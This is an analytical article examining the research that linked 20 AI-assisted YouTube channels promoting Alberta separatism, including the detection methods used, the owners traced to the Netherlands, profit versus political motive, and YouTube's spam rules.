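DutchNews.nl's *Dutch trio behind wave of fake Canadian propaganda videos* (2026) summarises the CBC as finding that the actors thought their recordings were auditions for different jobs and had not agreed to let anyone use them. That matches the Calgary man's account but seems too broad for the whole group. Some hosts appeared repeatedly, whereas an audition tape might fill a video or two. Four human narrators also recorded near-identical introductions to their channels, which looks more like assigned work than an audition.

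The regular presenters may still have been unaware of the wider network, since a freelancer with one client would have no particular reason to know about 19 similar channels or who owned them. They are less likely to have believed everything they read out. The actor who claimed to have spoken to people in three British Columbia towns would have known whether he had. But actors perform first-person scripts for a living, and he may have thought of the Canadian commentator as just another character.

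### Old accounts with new names

Ross and colleagues found that a few of the 20 accounts contained videos up to 18 years old that had nothing to do with Alberta. During the study, one channel deleted its videos and switched to true crime.

Ross and colleagues explain that platforms often judge an account's trustworthiness partly by its age, so buying and rebranding an old account can work better than starting a new one. An established channel may also come with subscribers, who remain when its name changes. YouTube gives every channel a permanent identifier, but the owner can replace the channel's name, description and videos.

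Such accounts are sold openly. In *Chameleon Channels*, Cuevas, Horta Ribeiro and Christin (2025) monitored the marketplace Fameswap from October 2024 to March 2025 and found 4,641 YouTube channels for sale, with 823 million subscribers between them. Their asking prices totaled $160.4 million. Disclosed sale prices were much lower, averaging $731, though the larger deals may have happened in private.

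The researchers then tracked the channels, counting one as repurposed if its new name had no visible connection with the old one and its description did not mention or link to its former identity. By that definition, 1,024 of the channels changed identity during the study. One channel, with 1.19 million subscribers, switched from entertaining facts to political news and kept no trace of its old identity.

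Of the repurposed channels, 545 (53%) went on to cover subjects that YouTube's policies treat as sensitive. These included 374 with ideological content, a broad category that includes news, politics, health and religion. The researchers did not check whether any of it was false. AI-generated material appeared on 11% of the repurposed channels, compared with 2% of a sample of ordinary channels.

Subscribers mostly stayed, and on average the repurposed channels gained followers over the next 12 weeks, often substantially. They also grew faster than channels that were for sale but had kept their identity. Cuevas and colleagues take this to mean that most people did not notice the change. Part of the difference may be because a channel that starts posting again usually grows faster than one that sits idle while its owner looks for a buyer. The risk of punishment was also modest, since about 85%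 of the marketplace channels were still online after 200 days and the repurposed ones fared no worse than the rest.

People who run many accounts can change them in groups. In its later study of 26 political channels, DFRLab found clusters that shifted to new themes together, and eight channels that stopped posting and restarted at the same time. Lavigne and colleagues saw groups of the Facebook pages change names simultaneously. Operators like these use their channels for whatever subject is attracting viewers that month.

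A purchase is a plausible explanation for a channel with videos from 18 years ago, but nobody has shown that the owners of the Alberta channels bought their old accounts. They could have reused their own accounts or taken over someone else's. The videos alone can't establish whether or when an account changed hands.

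## How researchers linked the 20 channels

YouTube does not publish who owns a channel, so Ross and colleagues linked the accounts through publicly available titles, speech, soundtracks and comments. They argue that the channels are too similar to be independent. The strength of that argument depends on how the team picked the channels, and on how similar unconnected channels would be if their creators copied whatever does well on YouTube.

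### From one channel to twenty

Ross and colleagues started with the Canadian Reporter, a channel already known from a Canadian Press fact check that ran in the Calgary Journal as *Spam videos use actors to spread false Canadian political news*. They searched YouTube using all of the channel's video titles and found more than 1,000 channels, then kept the 35 whose titles had nearly identical phrasing. They reviewed those 35 by hand and removed accounts that were real or could plausibly be real, along with any that did not focus on Alberta's secession, which left 20.

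The team compared titles by Levenshtein distance, which is the smallest number of single-character changes (inserting, deleting or replacing a character) that turns one piece of text into another. A common way to convert this into a similarity score is to divide the distance by the length of the longer text and subtract the result from 1, so that identical texts score 1. Take two invented titles:

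- Alberta Just SHOCKED Ottawa
- Alberta Just SHOCKS Ottawa

Replacing the E with an S and deleting the D makes the titles identical, so the distance is two. The longer title has 27 characters, counting spaces, so the similarity is 1 − 2/27, or 0.93. This is above the 0.90 threshold that Ross and colleagues used for their chart of titles shared by five or more channels. If one title had SHOCKED where the other had STUNNED, the distance would be four and the similarity 0.85, so the pair would fall below the threshold even though the titles mean the same thing.

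The score measures copied wording and is mostly unaffected by shared opinions, which makes it suitable for linking channels. Small wording changes lower it less in longer titles. For example, replacing SHOCKED with STUNNED in a 70-character title would still leave a similarity of 0.94.

The figure of 0.90 applies only to the chart. Ross and colleagues describe the threshold for the earlier step, which cut more than 1,000 channels to 35, only as "very high". They also don't say how many matching titles a channel needed. That number matters because one match among 200 videos might be a coincidence.

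The researchers also give two reasons for rejecting channels by hand but don't say how many of the 15 fell under each. The breakdown matters because any real account among the 35 had passed the title test and was therefore a false alarm. Near-identical titles are a good sign of a hidden operation if only one of the 35 was real, but a weaker one if ten were, because that would mean plenty of ordinary YouTubers write titles this way.

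The researchers narrowed the list from 35 channels to 20 partly because of what they wanted to study. They left out channels about US politics, world politics and Iran, and they expect that whatever is behind the Alberta videos extends beyond Alberta. The 20 channels may belong to one larger business or to several. The search would also have missed any channel by the same makers whose titles were worded differently.

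### Five signals

With the channels chosen, the team measured five kinds of resemblance between them: in their transcripts, news clips, titles, introductions and claims.

The researchers weighted words in the transcripts by TF-IDF ("term frequency–inverse document frequency"), which multiplies how often a word occurs in one text by how rare it is across all the texts. Rarity is typically calculated as the logarithm of the number of texts divided by the number that contain the word. If all 20 channels use "Alberta", its rarity is log(20/20), or zero, so the word gets no weight. If only two channels use "bombshell", its rarity is log(20/2), or about 2.3 with natural logarithms, so the word gets a high weight.

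Each channel then becomes a list of weights, one for every word, and the cosine of the angle between two lists shows how alike they are. Suppose the only words are "bombshell" and "reckoning", and channel A has weights of 3 and 1. Channel B, with weights of 6 and 2, uses both words twice as much but in the same proportions, so its cosine with A is 1 and the cosine distance (1 minus the cosine) is 0. Channel C has weights of 1 and 3, so its cosine with A is (3×1 + 1×3) / (√10 × √10), or 0.6, and the distance is 0.4.

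The team found shared clips by audio fingerprinting, the kind of technique phone apps use to recognise songs. Software reduces a sound clip to a compact pattern, often based on its strongest frequencies and their timing, and looks for the same pattern in other recordings. Modest changes in volume or compression don't usually prevent a match. Ross and colleagues report that the channels shared over 25,000 segments of news clips.

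It is unclear whether the 25,000 figure counts clips or matches between videos. Ten videos that use the same clip form 45 pairs, so about 560 such clips would produce 25,000 matches. Either way, the channels reused a lot of material. But one person could manage to trim 560 clips in eleven months, while trimming 25,000 would need a team or some automation.

The researchers used Levenshtein distance again, this time to compare titles between the chosen channels. They compared introductions by watching the videos themselves, and noticed that the four human narrators' welcome videos were nearly identical.

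To find repeated claims, the team extracted about 300,000 claims from the transcripts, or roughly four for every minute of video. A small language model called Harrier turned each claim into an embedding, a list of numbers that places sentences with similar meanings close together. An algorithm called HDBSCAN then grouped claims that were densely clustered and left out those with few neighbours. Ross and colleagues describe 20 recurring themes and say that channels repeated the same claims verbatim across weeks.

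The verbatim repetition is much better evidence that the channels were linked than the grouping by meaning, because an embedding would put "Ottawa takes Alberta's money" close to "the federal government drains our wealth", and any real separatist might say either.

### One graph from five signals

The team represented the network as a graph, which is a set of points with lines between them. Each point is a channel, and 20 channels make 190 possible pairs. The team rescaled each of the five signals to run from 0 to 1, then combined them into one weight for the line between two channels.

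A pair of channels might score 0.8 for transcripts, 0.6 for clips, 0.9 for titles, 0 for introductions and 0.5 for claims. If all five scores count equally, the line between the two channels has a weight of 2.8/5, or 0.56. Without the title score, the weight would be 1.9/4, or about 0.48.

There is a good case for leaving the titles out of the evidence, because Ross and colleagues picked the channels for their nearly identical titles, so finding that similarity again adds no information. The informative result was the earlier finding that at most 3.5% of the channels in the search results worded their titles so much like the Canadian Reporter's. The selection probably inflates other signals too, because channels with the same titles tend to cover the same stories with the same footage and vocabulary.

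The researchers don't publish the weights they gave the signals or say how the graph changes without the titles. If the rescaling set the most similar pair to 1, as is common, a score of 1 could describe two nearly identical channels or only the closest pair in a loose group. Scores for the six authentic Albertan channels on the same scale would have helped readers tell which.

In *Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior on TikTok*, Luceri, Salkar and colleagues (2025) started with about 793,000 videos on the 2024 US election, posted by 238,000 users, and looked for accounts that behaved far more alike than the rest. When comparing posting times, for example, they discarded every link between accounts below the 99.5th percentile of similarity and then kept only the best-connected accounts. Ross and colleagues, by contrast, began with a channel they already distrusted and gathered others like it,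 so they could not say how unusual the resemblance was among political channels in general.

The TikTok study also suggests caution with transcripts. Luceri and colleagues linked users whose videos contained similar speech, but the network remained too dense to be useful even after strict filtering, because unrelated people reused the same rally footage and news reports. The Alberta videos also relied heavily on news clips. Unless the team removed the speech in those clips, each shared clip also raised the transcript score, so the same resemblance counted twice. Ross and colleagues call their five signals "independent", which seems too strong.

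Shared audio can mislead in much the same way. Wohlert, Vega and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Coordination on Short-Video Platforms*, studied TikTok posts before the 2024 European Parliament election in Germany. About half of the users in their data had used the same audio track as another user at least once, partly because TikTok suggests tracks to people who are posting. The accounts in one large cluster shared a dance song that right-wing supporters had adopted, but showed no clear signs of automation. A clip of Carney speaking might similarly link unrelated YouTube channels, since everybody who covers the speech will use it.

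Wohlert and colleagues kept each signal in its own layer, so a reader can see whether two accounts match on every signal or only one. They set their cut-offs for speech and images using 20 pairs of videos that two people had labelled by hand. This test set was tiny, but it gave them some idea of how often the software was right. Ross and colleagues report no equivalent check of their coordination signals.

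### Vocabulary and uniformity

Ross and colleagues also charted the channels by how varied their language was and how uniform their videos were. The 20 channels sat close together, with repetitive language and very uniform videos, while the authentic channels were more spread out.

The researchers measured the variety of words by the type-token ratio, which is the number of different words in a text divided by the total number of words. The sentence "Ottawa takes and Ottawa takes and Alberta pays" has eight words but only five different ones, so its ratio is 5/8, or about 0.63.

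The researchers measured uniformity with the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation divided by the mean. They calculated it for the length of a channel's videos and the speed of the speech. A lower coefficient means a more uniform channel. For example, if one channel posts videos of 15, 16 and 17 minutes and another posts videos of 4, 14 and 30 minutes, both average 16 minutes. Their standard deviations are about 0.8 and 10.7 minutes, so their coefficients are 0.05 and 0.67.

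A well-known flaw of the type-token ratio is that it falls as a text gets longer. Repeating the Ottawa sentence gives sixteen words but only five different ones, so the ratio halves. The ratio falls more slowly in ordinary speech because speakers keep using new words. As a rough rule, vocabulary grows with the square root of length, so a transcript four times as long has twice as many different words and half the ratio.

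The network's channels averaged about 61 hours of video each, or about 550,000 words at an ordinary speaking pace. Ross and colleagues do not give the equivalent figure for the authentic channels. Longer transcripts look more repetitive, so the chart overstates the network's repetitiveness if the authentic channels had less material and understates it if they had more, which is possible for hosts who talk for hours. Using a sample of the same length from every channel, such as 50,000 words, would remove the problem.

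The coefficient of variation doesn't have this flaw, but most of the 20 channels used synthetic voices, and a synthetic voice keeps a steady pace whoever uses it. The five channels with human narrators are a better test. If their videos were as regular as the others, the regularity probably came from the scripts.

Both measures indicate much more about how the videos are made than about who makes them. Two strangers who each ask a language model for a 16-minute script about Alberta could easily end up in the same part of the chart. The chart compares the 20 channels only with real secessionists, so it shows that the channels differ from sincere commentators, which was already fairly clear from the narrators' mistakes. To tell whether the channels are a network or only the same kind of video, researchers would need to add AI-made channels known to have separate owners.

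### The commenters

The comments are a different kind of evidence because they come from accounts other than the channels. Ross and colleagues found 11,463 accounts that had commented at least three times and on more than one channel. About 4,900 of these accounts (43%) were active on three or more channels.

The 4,900 commenters were at most about a tenth of everyone who commented, so the 43% is not a share of all commenters. Elsewhere, the researchers mention a group of 491 accounts that made up less than 1% of all commenters, which means there were more than 49,100 in total.

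The researchers also found that the commenters shared by any two channels were overwhelmingly these multi-channel accounts. This is close to true by definition, since any account that comments on two channels is a multi-channel account. They say the ratio far exceeds what is typical of independent channels with a shared audience, but give no figure for such channels.

The 1% of accounts that looked most coordinated, roughly 115, are more suspicious. They appeared on up to 13 of the 20 channels and responded to new videos within minutes. They appeared together on the same videos about a hundred times as often as random groups of equally active accounts.

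Matching the groups for activity rules out the possibility that these people simply comment a lot, but shared interests could still explain the pattern. YouTube recommends similar videos to the same viewers and can notify subscribers about new uploads, so a hundred devoted fans of angry videos about Ottawa might behave this way.

The comparison also has a statistical problem, because the most synchronised 1% of any crowd will be far more synchronised than a random group. A fairer test would be to shuffle the comments among accounts many times, pick out the top 1% after each shuffle, and check whether the real group still stands out. The team could also have run the same analysis on people who comment on the authentic channels.

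Even if some of the accounts are fake, the channels may not have a common owner, because one person can sell comments to several customers. Ross and colleagues seem to accept that they could not settle the matter, because they asked YouTube for data on comment times, account ages and posting patterns "sufficient to distinguish organic engagement from coordinated activity".

### Copying or coordination

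DFRLab inferred "a degree of coordination" among the 20 channels from cases like the reworded script that appeared on three of them within a few days. Separate owners who watched one another closely could also have produced that overlap in the same time. Anyone can see a rival's title and download the video, and a language model can reword the transcript in seconds.

A copycat would probably take the title, script, claims and clips together, so one act of copying could produce four of the five signals. Luceri and colleagues write that confidence should grow when several signals coincide, which is right as long as the signals can go wrong separately. If each signal had a one in five chance of appearing between two unconnected channels, and the signals were independent, all five would appear together once in 3,125 cases. If a single act of copying produced four of them, that would rise to once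 in 25.

| Evidence | How a stranger could produce it | What would count against copying |
|---|---|---|
| Matching titles | Paste in a title that did well | Uploads minutes apart, before anyone could see how the title did |
| Similar transcripts and repeated claims | Reword a rival's transcript | New scripts that match on the day they appear |
| Shared clips | Cut them from a rival's video, or find the same broadcast | Identical edits, with footage that no rival had yet posted |
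| Matching introductions | Give a rival's introduction to another actor | Drafts, payments or instructions from the same client |
| Shared commenters | Attract the same viewers, or buy comments from the same seller | The same accounts arriving within minutes, far more often than real fans do |

Much of this depends on timing, because the upload times could show whether the channels copied one another or had a common source. Ross and colleagues say that near-identical titles went up on several channels "simultaneously", but they don't say whether that means the same minute or the same week. If one channel always posted first and the others followed a day later, copying would be the natural explanation. If the channels posted within minutes of each other, or took turns at going first, they probably had a common source.

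Luceri and colleagues found the stronger pattern in 68 TikTok accounts, all named after the same presidential candidate. The accounts used identical sequences of hashtags and posted one after another, less than five minutes apart, which a copycat would struggle to keep up for long.

Wohlert and colleagues found repetition more informative than timing, because people who do common things will sometimes do them at the same moment by chance. Repetition helps rule out coincidence, but it is less useful for ruling out copying, since someone who makes a living from other people's scripts will copy them repeatedly.

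Of the five signals, the matching introductions are the hardest to explain by copying. A copycat wants whatever attracts views, and a channel's welcome video is presumably not what made it popular. Someone also had to get four different people to record nearly the same speech. The fast commenters are the next hardest to explain, because copying a script does not bring over the original channel's audience, although YouTube's recommendations might. Long runs of identical edits would also be good evidence, if the clips turned out to share them. The titles, transcripts and claims are the easiest to copy.

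The similar introductions could also mean that the owners learned from the same teacher. Pixel Envy's *Dutch YouTubers Behind Alberta Separatist Videos, Finds CBC News* quotes the broadcaster's finding that two of three people it identified in the Netherlands had attended the same online course on making faceless channels. A course could give every student the same introduction, title formulas and advice about hiring actors, though nobody has shown that this one did. A few people who share templates, freelancers or software could also leave the same traces, so the possibilities are not limited to one owner or 20 strangers.

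The channels are very unlikely to have all developed their videos independently. The four with matching introductions plausibly shared a client or template, but the evidence linking all 20 to one operation is much weaker. Buffalo Toronto Public Media reported Dutch connections for at least three channels, which leaves most of the network unexplained.

The account records might be more informative than further comparison of the videos. Lavigne and colleagues, who studied made-up news on Facebook, found that people had also created the pages in synchronised batches, a pattern that copying a rival's posts would not produce. Ross and colleagues asked YouTube for the creation and ownership history of the Alberta channels, which could settle whether the channels had a common owner.

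Patrick Lennox, a former criminal intelligence manager for the federal police in Alberta, reviewed the study for Rusnell and drew firmer conclusions. He saw an "American-led attempt" to normalise annexation and called the coordination "so obvious". None of the five signals indicates nationality, and later tracing led to the Netherlands.

Coordination doesn't establish a motive either. One cluster that Luceri and colleagues found used duplicated videos to sell both Republican and Democratic merchandise. The accounts were plainly working together, but their operators seem to have cared more about sales than about which party won.

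### The use of Claude

Ross and colleagues say they used AI at every stage of the research, from collecting the data to analysing the network and drafting the text. Their main tool was Claude, a model from the American company Anthropic. They wanted to test what AI-assisted research could produce in a short time. They say they reviewed, tested and verified all the code and content.

The disclosed use of AI is not a reason to dismiss the results. The bigger worry is that the code might contain an error the reviewers missed, which can happen with human programmers too. Outsiders could check for errors by using the available transcripts to redo the comparisons of wording, the search for repeated claims and the vocabulary measure, preferably with samples of equal length. They would need the original videos to check the clips and introductions, but many of the accounts that the CBC investigated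 are no longer online.

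## Who ran the channels and why

Ross and colleagues flagged the 20 channels as a "potential covert influence operation" but left their origin and intent open. They wrote that the makers might have picked Alberta's secession because it brought easy engagement, though the exaggerated grievances and talk of annexation made political influence "a plausible objective".

Ross told Rusnell, who covered the findings for the online magazine The Tyee, that he couldn't rule out "engagement farming for profit", but that the extreme language also suggested a political motive. He said it was hard to choose between the two without knowing who owned the channels or who their target audience was. A week later, his co-author Aengus Bridgman emphasised the money, saying in The Star's *AI 'slopaganda' polluting Canada separatism conversation* (2026) that polarising subjects such as Alberta separatism are lucrative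 for the people who make AI slop.

### The case for political influence

The best evidence of a political purpose is that favourable talk of joining the United States was far more common on these channels than on the authentic ones. Someone who only wanted to imitate Alberta's separatists would presumably have ended up with roughly their mix of opinions. The additional support for annexation would have suited anyone who wanted Albertans to get used to the idea of American statehood.

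The circumstances also look suspicious, because the owners hid who they were and published steadily in the months before and during a petition drive. Ross and colleagues pointed to an earlier covert political outlet, the Russian-funded Tenet Media, which was exposed in 2024. Its YouTube channel drew 15 million views in a year, and the Alberta network drew more than twice as many.

Patrick Lennox, the former police intelligence manager who saw an American-led effort behind the videos, made the strongest claim. He called the study's quantitative evidence "extraordinary". He told Rusnell that academics would not link the videos directly to American financiers or to influencers in Trump's MAGA movement, but that any common-sense reader would see "an influence job".

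Lennox based his claim of American leadership on his interpretation of the videos' content, though, and made it before journalists had publicly traced any owner. The study identifies no American client, payment or instruction, and the Americans whom reporters found were hired presenters. His claim better describes the wider debate, in which American officials and broadcasters were openly encouraging Alberta's separatists.

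The annexation talk also has a commercial explanation. Trump had already made "51st state" famous, and the phrase gives American viewers a reason to click on a story about a Canadian province. Most of the few commenters who mentioned where they lived named places in the United States. The scripts contain other mistakes, so a foreign scriptwriter might also have confused independence with statehood.

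### The trail to the Netherlands

CBC News's visual investigations unit traced the first owners. Its reporter Eric Szeto told Buffalo Toronto Public Media that one early clue was that Twitter accounts associated with the YouTube channels had been created in the Netherlands. He thought this was interesting but not enough to go on.

The team then looked for the presenters. The voice actor from Calgary gave them the scripts and contacts he had received, and Szeto eventually telephoned the owners. Szeto told Thomas that he had wondered whether they would be Russian or American but had never considered that they might be Dutch, according to *Hoe een Nederlands netwerk anoniem rijk wordt met AI-video's vol misleiding*, a November 2026 article for the Dutch investigative programme Pointer. As far as Szeto and his colleagues could tell, the owners wanted money and had no government behind them.

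The investigation linked three people to at least three channels, but some later coverage makes its findings sound broader. DutchNews.nl wrote that three Dutch nationals were behind "a wave of propaganda videos" and then immediately cited the 20 channels and their 40 million views, so a reader could easily conclude that the trio ran them all. It also said the Canadian researchers had found a coordinated effort to profit from the country's tensions, although they had left the motive open.

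Vermanen and Thomas write in *Hoe ruim 50 dubieuze Nederlandse Youtube-kanalen tonnen verdienen met AI-video's*, another Pointer article from the same month, that the CBC traced the most successful channels. If those include the Canadian Reporter, channels with Dutch links account for more than a third of the network's views. Even then, up to 17 of the 20 channels would have no publicly known owner.

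Thomas found that all three people had taken a course from a Dutch company called Faceless Education, although Pixel Envy quoted the CBC as saying that two had. Customers pay a few thousand euros for the company's owner, Niels van der Linde, or one of his coaches to teach them how to build a faceless channel. Faceless Education denied that it intended to influence politics or had any connection to the Alberta separatist movement.

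The company later told Vermanen and Thomas that it distanced itself from channels containing misinformation and instructed students to avoid political, sensational and socially sensitive subjects. But the reporters found that one of the three Alberta channel owners was now working there as a coach. He told them he would not start any more political channels.

The company's denial is plausible, since it can earn its fees whatever its students publish. But employing one of the three as a coach is somewhat at odds with its advice to stay away from politics. Vermanen and Thomas also found that several Dutch online courses on faceless channels encouraged students to look for subjects that cause an uproar, because more views bring more money. They did not say which courses gave that advice.

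### What the owners admitted

Accounts differ on who admitted involvement. Buffalo Toronto Public Media reported that at least one owner admitted to the CBC that he was behind the content and later denied it. According to DutchNews.nl, one of the three admitted involvement to the Dutch broadcaster BNR and the other two denied it. The coach's promise not to start any more political channels implies that he had run at least one.

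These statements could have come from one man or from several. One man might have confessed to the CBC, retracted his confession, and then spoken to BNR once his name was public. Either way, at least one Dutch owner has acknowledged his part on the record, so the evidence for a Dutch link includes more than scripts and account locations.

The most detailed account is the owner's interview with BNR, which Pixel Envy's *Dutch Broadcaster Confirms Identity of Someone Running an Alberta Separatist YouTube Channel* quoted in machine translation. He said that the affair "came out of nowhere" and that he would have adjusted the content if he had known earlier that it was a problem. He said he was now changing course because of the attention in Canada.

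He also denied that a coordinated network was trying to fuel separatism in Alberta. He said the channels' owners did not work together, and that many of the videos existed because channels "look away from each other". This is probably a mistranslation of the Dutch verb *afkijken*, which means to copy from someone.

This account suits him, because copying sounds more innocent than coordinated deception. It also fits most of the similarities between the channels, but not the matching introductions. His surprise is harder to believe if the Canadian Reporter was one of his channels, since the Canadian Press had exposed its false claims and its use of a hired host five months earlier. But he may have known little about other people's channels.

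### What the channels could have earned

Pixel Envy, a technology blog, estimated that the Canadian Reporter had earned between $3,960 and $63,360 from advertising. The channel had drawn about 15.5 million views since 1 May 2025, or roughly 44,000 a day. Social Blade, a website that estimates YouTubers' earnings, gives a range equivalent to $0.25 to $4 per thousand views. That works out to between $11 and $176 a day, and the blog's totals match 360 days of earnings at those rates.

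The same rates give a rough idea of what the rest of the network could have earned, taking its total as 40 million views.

| | Views | Income at $0.25 per thousand | Income at $4 per thousand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canadian Reporter, one year | 15.8 million | $3,960 | $63,360 |
| The other 19 channels together | 24 million | $6,000 | $96,000 |
| Average for each of those 19 | 1.3 million | about $300 | about $5,000 |
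| Average video on the network | 8,900 | about $2 | about $36 |

Buffalo Toronto Public Media reported that the owners made "potentially thousands of dollars per month". That is possible for the Canadian Reporter, which would have needed about $1.50 per thousand views to make $2,000 a month. It is unlikely for most of the others, because even at the high rate, the average smaller channel would have made a little over $400 a month before its owner paid for editing or a presenter.

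The true rate may have been near the top of the range. In mid-November 2026, Vermanen and Thomas reported in *YouTube verwijdert 21 dubieuze AI-kanalen na vragen Pointer* that 21 other faceless channels had drawn 94.7 million views and earned nearly €400,000 from advertising, or about €4.20 per thousand views. At that rate, the Canadian Reporter would have earned about €66,000 in a year and the whole network nearly €170,000.

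Those totals are more likely too high than too low. Some of the 21 channels gave pension advice, and advertisers probably pay more to reach people planning their retirement than people angry at Ottawa. Nobody outside YouTube and the channels' owners knows how many of the Alberta videos carried advertisements.

The Canadian Reporter also sold monthly subscriptions for $1.50 to $10.50 and had a page on the donation site Buy Me a Coffee, where Pixel Envy counted two subscribers. Asking viewers for small payments is what a business would do. A covert political operation might do the same to look ordinary, but that seems less likely given the effort involved and how few people subscribed.

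People start these channels hoping to earn far more. Noah Morris, a well-known Dutch maker of faceless channels, said on a podcast that a few people had been earning €100,000 a month from videos about the US elections. Another, Wanner Aarts, said political channels earned €2,000 to €3,000 a day. Thomas quotes both men but does not connect either to the Alberta channels. These are podcast boasts, but they help explain why someone in the Netherlands might make videos about Canadian politics.

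The poor returns on most of the channels are consistent with either a profit motive or a political sponsor. Someone seeking profit could start several cheap channels and need only one to succeed, while a sponsored channel doesn't need to make money.

### Politics as a way to make money

One-sided videos can come from people who don't care which side wins. Yotam Ophir, a communications professor at the University at Buffalo, gave Buffalo Toronto Public Media the example of teenagers in Macedonia who created hundreds of fake pro-Trump accounts in 2016. They chose Trump because accounts supporting Hillary Clinton attracted less engagement. The people behind the Alberta videos could likewise have attacked Ottawa to attract engagement.

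Newer businesses have used much the same methods as the Alberta channels. *Paid actors, AI writing* (Tani, 2026) described "ghost creators" in the United States who reached millions of viewers with nearly identical, sensationalised videos attacking Democrats. Thomas found the title of an old video by Morris, "Kamala Harris goes PARABOLIC In SHOCKING FINAL Election Day Polls", which uses capital letters much as the Canadian Reporter's titles did.

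Content for both sides is a better sign of a commercial motive, because a committed activist would have little reason to make it. Aarts asked on a podcast why anyone would play one side of politics when they could play both, and suggested starting channels for Trump and for Kamala Harris during an election. He told Thomas that his own channels had carried positive television content about Trump and that he had published nothing political since August 2023. Morris called his videos political commentary and satire.

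The Alberta network shows some evidence of the same indifference. The Canadian Reporter leaned both ways, and another channel switched from Alberta to true crime during the study. Separatists were collecting signatures for much of that period, so a campaigner for secession would have had good reason to keep covering Alberta.

In the Media Ecosystem Observatory's later study of made-up news on Facebook, Lavigne and colleagues described the pages they found as commercially motivated, a conclusion that Ross and colleagues had not been willing to draw about the YouTube channels. The Facebook operation had published 355,296 posts since 2025, about 80 times the number of videos in the Alberta study, and those posts had drawn more than 95 million reactions, comments and shares.

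The source of the income was also easier to see with the Facebook posts, which sent readers to websites full of fabricated news where Google's advertising systems and other automated exchanges placed advertisements. Researchers could visit the sites to see who was paying, and found that Canadian companies and public bodies were unknowingly funding them. YouTube handles both the advertisements and the payments within its own system, so outsiders can see a video's views but not what its owner earned.

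Researchers could check whether the Dutch owners' other channels served opposing sides, as the Facebook pages did. If the same people also made outraged videos for Canadian federalists or opponents of annexation, that would be hard to reconcile with a campaign for Alberta to join the United States.

### Russian and American promotion of secession

Governments and political activists abroad were also interested in Alberta. Kolga, Phillips and colleagues studied this for DisinfoWatch, a Canadian platform that monitors disinformation. They emphasise that foreigners did not create the separatist movement and that Albertans' grievances are real. rdnewsNOW covered the study on 6 May in *Foreign actors producing more false content about Alberta separatism* (2026).

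The first of two main pieces of evidence of Russian involvement is a pair of websites, including albertaseparatist.com, that the security company Recorded Future attributed to a covert Russian operation called Storm-1516. The sites were promoting separatism by May 2025 and had matching TikTok and YouTube accounts, but few people seem to have engaged with them. They published one article about which country would be the first to recognise an independent Alberta.

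The other part concerns the Pravda network, a large group of websites that republish pro-Kremlin material. Kolga and colleagues searched its Canadian section from 24 December 2025 to 25 April 2026 and found 67 articles about "Alberta", "Albertans" or the "51st state", compared with 14 about Ontario. The comparison is a little unfair, because "51st state" usually refers to the whole of Canada and only Alberta had a secession petition in the news. The output was also modest. At their average pace, the 20 YouTube channels published more videos in a week than the section published articles on these subjects in four months.

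Americans who promoted Alberta's secession mostly did so openly. Separatist leaders said they had met senior US officials at least three times, and Kolga and colleagues call for further investigation into a claim that the two sides had discussed a $500 billion line of credit for an independent Alberta. Steve Bannon, a former Trump adviser, told his audience that Washington should recognise Alberta and put it on a path to statehood. The commentator Benny Johnson told his more than six million YouTube subscribers that "we would welcome it" as the 51st state.

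Johnson had also worked with Tenet Media, which allegedly received nearly $10 million in covert Russian funding. The US indictment charged two employees of the Russian state broadcaster RT, but not the commentators. Tenet's YouTube channel had 15 million views, so the alleged funding comes to more than $600 per thousand views, while Social Blade's highest advertising rate is $4. The comparison is loose because much of Tenet's value lay in commentators with large followings of their own. Nobody has found funding on a similar scale behind the Alberta channels.

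None of this evidence connects Russia or the US government to the 20 channels. The Storm-1516 websites and the network's first videos date from about the same month, but Canadians' interest in separatism had just peaked, which could have attracted both. Kolga and colleagues classify the channels separately, as "economic opportunists", and cite the CBC's finding of Dutch links. They also say the network's ultimate origin and intent remain unclear, so the category seems to be their judgement of the most likely motive.

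The study also describes Tenet Media as the point where Russian, American and profit-driven activity "appear to converge". It cites Russian funding for American commentators as evidence, but does not show any connection between Tenet and the Dutch owners or their channels.

Americans continued to promote secession openly until the vote. On 14 October 2026 the influencer Cash Jordan, who had 1.77 million subscribers, posted a video titled "Trump's Trade War Just SPLIT Canada… NOW ALBERTA VOTES TO LEAVE". DisinfoWatch's *U.S. Influencer Amplifies False Narratives About Canada to 1.5 Million YouTube Viewers* (2026) found that it combined Canadian broadcast clips with misleading economic claims. The title and clips would have fit on the network's channels, so a channel's style is not a good basis for inferring who owns it.

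The evidence supports profit more than politics as the motive for the channels with Dutch links. One owner told BNR that he ran his as a business with no political aims, the CBC reached the same conclusion, and the channels behaved much like other content farms. The motive is less certain for the channels with unidentified owners, and a political client could have paid a commercial producer without leaving any trace in the videos.

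### Why profit doesn't settle the political effect

An invented poll gives viewers the same false number whether the person behind it wants secession or advertising money. Ophir said that such videos distort Canadians' sense of what other Canadians think and provoke anger and fear. He also expected that over time, people who learn that foreigners are faking some of the debate would become cynical about the rest of it.

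A profit motive could make a video more inflammatory. Someone who earns money from views will keep the titles and claims that attract the most attention, and has little reason to protect a political cause from embarrassment. A campaigner for independence might have left out U.S. statehood because it puts many Albertans off, but a business could keep it in as long as people clicked.

An owner who earns money from advertising has little reason to seek out undecided voters in Alberta, as a political campaign would, because viewers in Ohio can bring in revenue too. Much of the network's audience may therefore have been unable to affect the referendum.

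Kolga and colleagues argue that profiteers have "the same erosive effect" as state propagandists. They measured Canadians' opinions about separatism and foreign interference, but not whether these videos changed viewers' opinions, so they are assuming that the effects are the same. The motive matters more for stopping the videos, because cutting off advertising income could put a content farm out of business but would hardly affect a government that was paying for propaganda.

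## What YouTube's rules covered and what the company did

YouTube already had rules that let it close channels like these or stop them from earning money. But it had written those rules mainly to deal with spam, and they only loosely fit a group of invented Albertan commentators.

### Spam and earnings

The most obvious ground for closing the channels was the ban on spam. YouTube's *Spam, deceptive practices and scams policies* defines video spam as excessive, repetitive or untargeted content that also does something worse, such as sending viewers to harmful software or promising them quick money. Nobody has accused the Alberta channels of that. However, the page's examples are broader than its definition, and include posting the same content across several channels and "auto-generated content that computers post without regard for quality or viewer experience". The first fits channels that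 shared clips and repeated claims word for word. The second would be harder to prove, because people narrated some videos and probably edited many more.

YouTube also bans misleading titles and thumbnails, including those that point to a recent news event the video doesn't address. The Canadian Reporter's "Wexit" video, which never discusses the deal it advertises, fits that example almost exactly. The channel's most popular video is harder to fault under this rule, because the narrator does talk about the provinces' supposed moves towards statehood. An uploader can therefore comply with the rule by telling the false story from the title at length in the video. The rule's general wording covers tricking people into believing a video is "something that it is not". A reviewer could stretch that to cover invented news, but none of the examples under that heading mentions it.

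YouTube responds to some violations with a warning first and then with strikes. It can terminate a channel that gets three strikes within 90 days, and it can also terminate a channel without following these steps.

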